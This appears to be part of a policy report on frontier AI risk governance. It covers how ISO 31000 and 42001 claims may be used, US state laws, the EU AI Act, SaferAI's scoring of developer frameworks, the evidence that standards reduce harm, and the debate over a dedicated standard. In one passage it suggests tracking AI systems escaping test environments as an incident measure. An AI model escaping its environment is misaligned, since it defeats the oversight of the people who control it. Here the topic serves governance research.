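| Claim | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| "We are certified to ISO 31000" | No. ISO rules out this use of the standard |
| "Our risk process follows ISO 31000" | Yes, if the developer can show how it carries out each step and says where it departs from the guidance |
| "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | Yes, if it also gives the scope, the issuer and the expiry date |
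| "Our model is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | No. The certificate is for the management system |
| "Our certificate shows that our models are safe" | No. The auditor does not decide how much risk is acceptable |

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 gives standards indirect legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't name ISO 31000 or require anyone to follow it. A developer could perhaps meet this requirement by stating that it had read ISO 31000 and used only its vocabulary. Outsiders could at least check and criticise that statement.

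The law is stricter once a developer has written its framework, because the developer must then comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that writes "we will follow ISO 31000" in its framework could therefore be fined for not following it, even though the standard itself is voluntary.

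Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since ISO 31000 uses words like "periodic" and "timely" without defining them. A commitment like "The head of security will approve every new permission in writing" is much easier to check. A company is therefore most exposed under the law when its commitments are specific, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to write vague ones. The $1 million fine is also small for the companies covered. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

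An assessor also has to find out which document the law makes binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Comparing that policy with the Frontier Compliance Framework line by line would show which promises Anthropic was willing to make legally binding.

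The final version of New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. As of December 2026, it is not yet in force. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date, and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register starting in November.

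Publication lets outsiders read a developer's promises but not check whether the developer keeps them. Audit laws such as Illinois' SB 315 are meant to provide that check. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor compares the company with. A developer with a weak framework can easily pass an audit against that framework. An auditor who uses an outside standard instead needs one specific enough that a company could fail it, and ISO 31000 is too general for that.

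### The two routes in EU law

The EU AI Act gives standards a more formal role through harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has recognised one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the company, but it no longer has to devise its own proof of compliance.

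CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers quality management by providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. When CEPA wrote about the standard, the Commission had not yet recognised it, and the EU had postponed some of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the presumption of conformity with the Act that a recognised standard would. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards and warns that small ones may struggle with the cost.

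The same European bodies are writing a separate standard on AI risk management. They already have one, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), which adopts the international guidance on AI risk unchanged. But that guidance follows ISO 31000, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

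Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects 2,000 applicants a year. If few of them find out, the risk to the employer's objectives might be small, but the risk to the applicants' rights is large either way. An employer could therefore follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and still miss the risks the law requires it to control. The guidance itself acknowledges that the different definitions of risk "can often cause confusion". The quality management standard came out first, and the new risk standard had not appeared by July 2026.

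Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Until a harmonised standard is available, a company can sign the EU code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. A fine that large gives a developer a much stronger reason to take the code seriously than California's $1 million penalty does.

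### Scoring the developers' frameworks

Outside researchers, who have no legal authority, have also compared the frameworks with established risk management. In the most detailed comparison, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 criteria to score the frameworks of 12 companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. They gave more credit for firm commitments, such as "we will", than for tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

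Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The study also calculates a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
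| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap in governance is the easiest to close, because companies in the industry have already written down most of what a good framework needs. Still, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. There is much less to copy in risk analysis and evaluation, where all 12 frameworks combined would score no higher than OpenAI's alone.

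No company scored above 10% for identifying kinds of risk not already on its list, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

These percentages measure how closely each company's framework matches SaferAI's idea of good practice, which draws on aviation and nuclear power but isn't the same as ISO 31000. The criteria come from the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and Campos also co-wrote the study. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that they favoured G42, but few people have the expertise to write such frameworks, and the same people often judge them.

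The ranking also depends on the weights, which are equal for the four areas. If risk identification and risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by about 32% to 31%, so a one-point difference between two companies means very little.

### Published text and actual conduct

The study scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company that works carefully but writes little scores lower than one that makes good promises and ignores them. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft when it wrote the final version of its framework. According to a footnote in the study, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

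A company can also earn credit for an ineffective provision. For example, it gets credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

Other studies rank the companies differently because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covers more of the companies' conduct, including governance, information sharing and current harms. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. In SaferAI's study, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, largely because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could lead to harm and how the company will monitor it after release. Both results can be right, since Meta may have written the clearer document while Google DeepMind did more safety work.

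The earlier *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed letter grades and acknowledged its own limits. It weights all its criteria equally, although they are unlikely to be equally important, and applying them takes so much judgement that few people could do it credibly. SaferAI addresses the second problem by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

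SaferAI's scores are hard to compare over time because its method changed after the first round, in 2024. That round counted all of a company's public documents, while later rounds counted only its framework. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported in July that Meta's score had risen from 14% to 22% in a year, but part of that rise may come from the change in method.

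The scores in the 2026 revision of the study are also out of date. The revision still assesses Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and a footnote explains that version 3 appeared after the assessment period had closed. Anthropic's 34% is therefore a score for a policy that still contained the pledge to pause. An assessor using the study in December 2026 should treat it as a list of questions to ask about the current policy, then look for evidence of conduct in the records and incidents described in earlier sections.

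### Does following the standards reduce harm?

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that established risk management works. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues describe the standards as "validated through decades of application in high-stakes sectors". Decades of use show that companies find the standards workable, but not that the standards saved lives. Flying has become much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, better navigation and independent accident investigators. Aviation regulators also enforce their own detailed rules, which have little to do with ISO 31000.

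Direct evidence on ISO 31000 is scarce, and one reason is that nobody can be certified to it. A researcher who wants to study ISO 9001, the quality management standard, can compare companies that hold a certificate with companies that don't. No equivalent list exists for ISO 31000, and a company that says it follows the guidance may mean almost anything. Researchers have mostly studied its neighbours:

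- **Company-wide risk management.** Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, found that US insurers with such a programme were worth roughly 20% more than comparable insurers without one. They identified the programmes from company reports and news stories.
- **Quality management.** Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were slightly more likely to report no injuries at all, but there was no evidence of a change in the total or average cost of injuries.
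- **Workplace safety systems.** Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research on occupational health and safety management systems. Most results were favourable, but the reviewers judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

The first study measures market value, which is the wrong measure here because it can rise when a company has fewer accidents or when it shifts their cost onto others. The other two studies are more relevant because they count injuries, but only those to the companies' own workers. An employer pays for at least some of that harm through insurance and lost time, but has no such incentive to protect a stranger on another continent.

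Selection bias is a problem for the whole literature, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a standard and would have had fewer accidents anyway. Matching each adopter with a similar company helps, but only with differences that researchers can observe, and they have no data on things like a chief executive's attitude to safety.

Catastrophes are also so rare that even a careful study would struggle to measure whether a standard prevents them. Suppose that following a standard halves a company's yearly chance of a major disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If a study followed 100 companies with the standard and 100 without it for ten years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second, with about a 22% chance of none in either group. The study would have to run for about 450 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at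 the usual level of significance.

Researchers could learn more by measuring more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments. They could check whether developers that test each safeguard after installing it have fewer escapes or detect them sooner. That would require common definitions and shared incident records, which developers don't yet have.

Until then, the case for ISO 31000 rests mainly on argument. A company that has never stated how much risk it will accept can't tell whether it has exceeded that amount, and no controlled study is needed to show this. That is a good reason to follow the standard's steps, but a developer can't conclude from it that following them has made its models safer by any particular amount.

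### The dispute over a dedicated standard

In a 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues recommend a dedicated standard for frontier AI, which could fill gaps in the general ones. For example, they find little guidance on how different kinds of company should divide responsibility for frontier AI. Anthropic makes little else, whereas at Google or Microsoft the people responsible for frontier AI work within a much larger business.

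A dedicated standard would also make the laws work better. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use international standards, but no existing standard fits them well. A dedicated one would give auditors something specific to check, and companies could no longer prevent comparison with their competitors by choosing their own terms.

One objection is that standards are slow. The current revision of ISO 31000 began in October 2024 and will finish in mid-2027 at the earliest. Recent measurements suggest that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would double about eight times over the revision period. ISO/IEC 23894, which focuses on narrow AI, came out in February 2023, just as general-purpose models were spreading.

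Critics also worry that industry would dominate the committees. National standards bodies vote on the standard, but a small working group usually writes it, and most of the people who know frontier AI in detail work for a few developers. Those developers can pay staff to attend meetings for three years, which a charity representing the public usually can't afford to do. Such a committee might produce a standard that every large developer already meets, so that certification would protect the companies from criticism without changing what they do.

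The third objection is that a standard could lock in today's practice before anyone knows whether it is right. An official standard can also displace others. When CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the standards bodies of 34 countries had six months to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. A frontier standard written in 2024 might well have required testing at fixed intervals of computing power, a practice that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since given up.

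Supporters reply that the standard can describe a stable process and leave the fast-changing details to technical guidance, which could change every few months. For example, the standard might require a developer to test each important safeguard before release, record how much time and access the testers had, and have someone outside the project approve the result. The guidance would specify which attacks to try this year and how many attempts to allow. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues point to existing, easily updated guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

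This is a good answer to the problem of speed, and SaferAI's results suggest which parts to prescribe and which to leave to guidance. Governance has a peer ceiling of 75%, so a committee could fairly confidently specify who approves a release, who can block it and what records they keep. Risk analysis and evaluation has a peer ceiling of 28%. Methods for estimating catastrophic risk belong in the guidance because nobody has validated them.

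Leaving the test details to separate guidance is a weaker answer to industry influence. The guidance determines how hard it is for a safeguard to pass a test. If a tester gets only ten attempts and one day, almost any filter will pass. Whoever writes the guidance therefore controls how strict the standard is, and an industry association can revise its own documents without the public comment and 75% vote that an ISO standard needs. The process standard would have to set rules for the guidance too, including rules that specify how many of its authors must come from outside the developers and require published reasons for any revision that makes a test easier.
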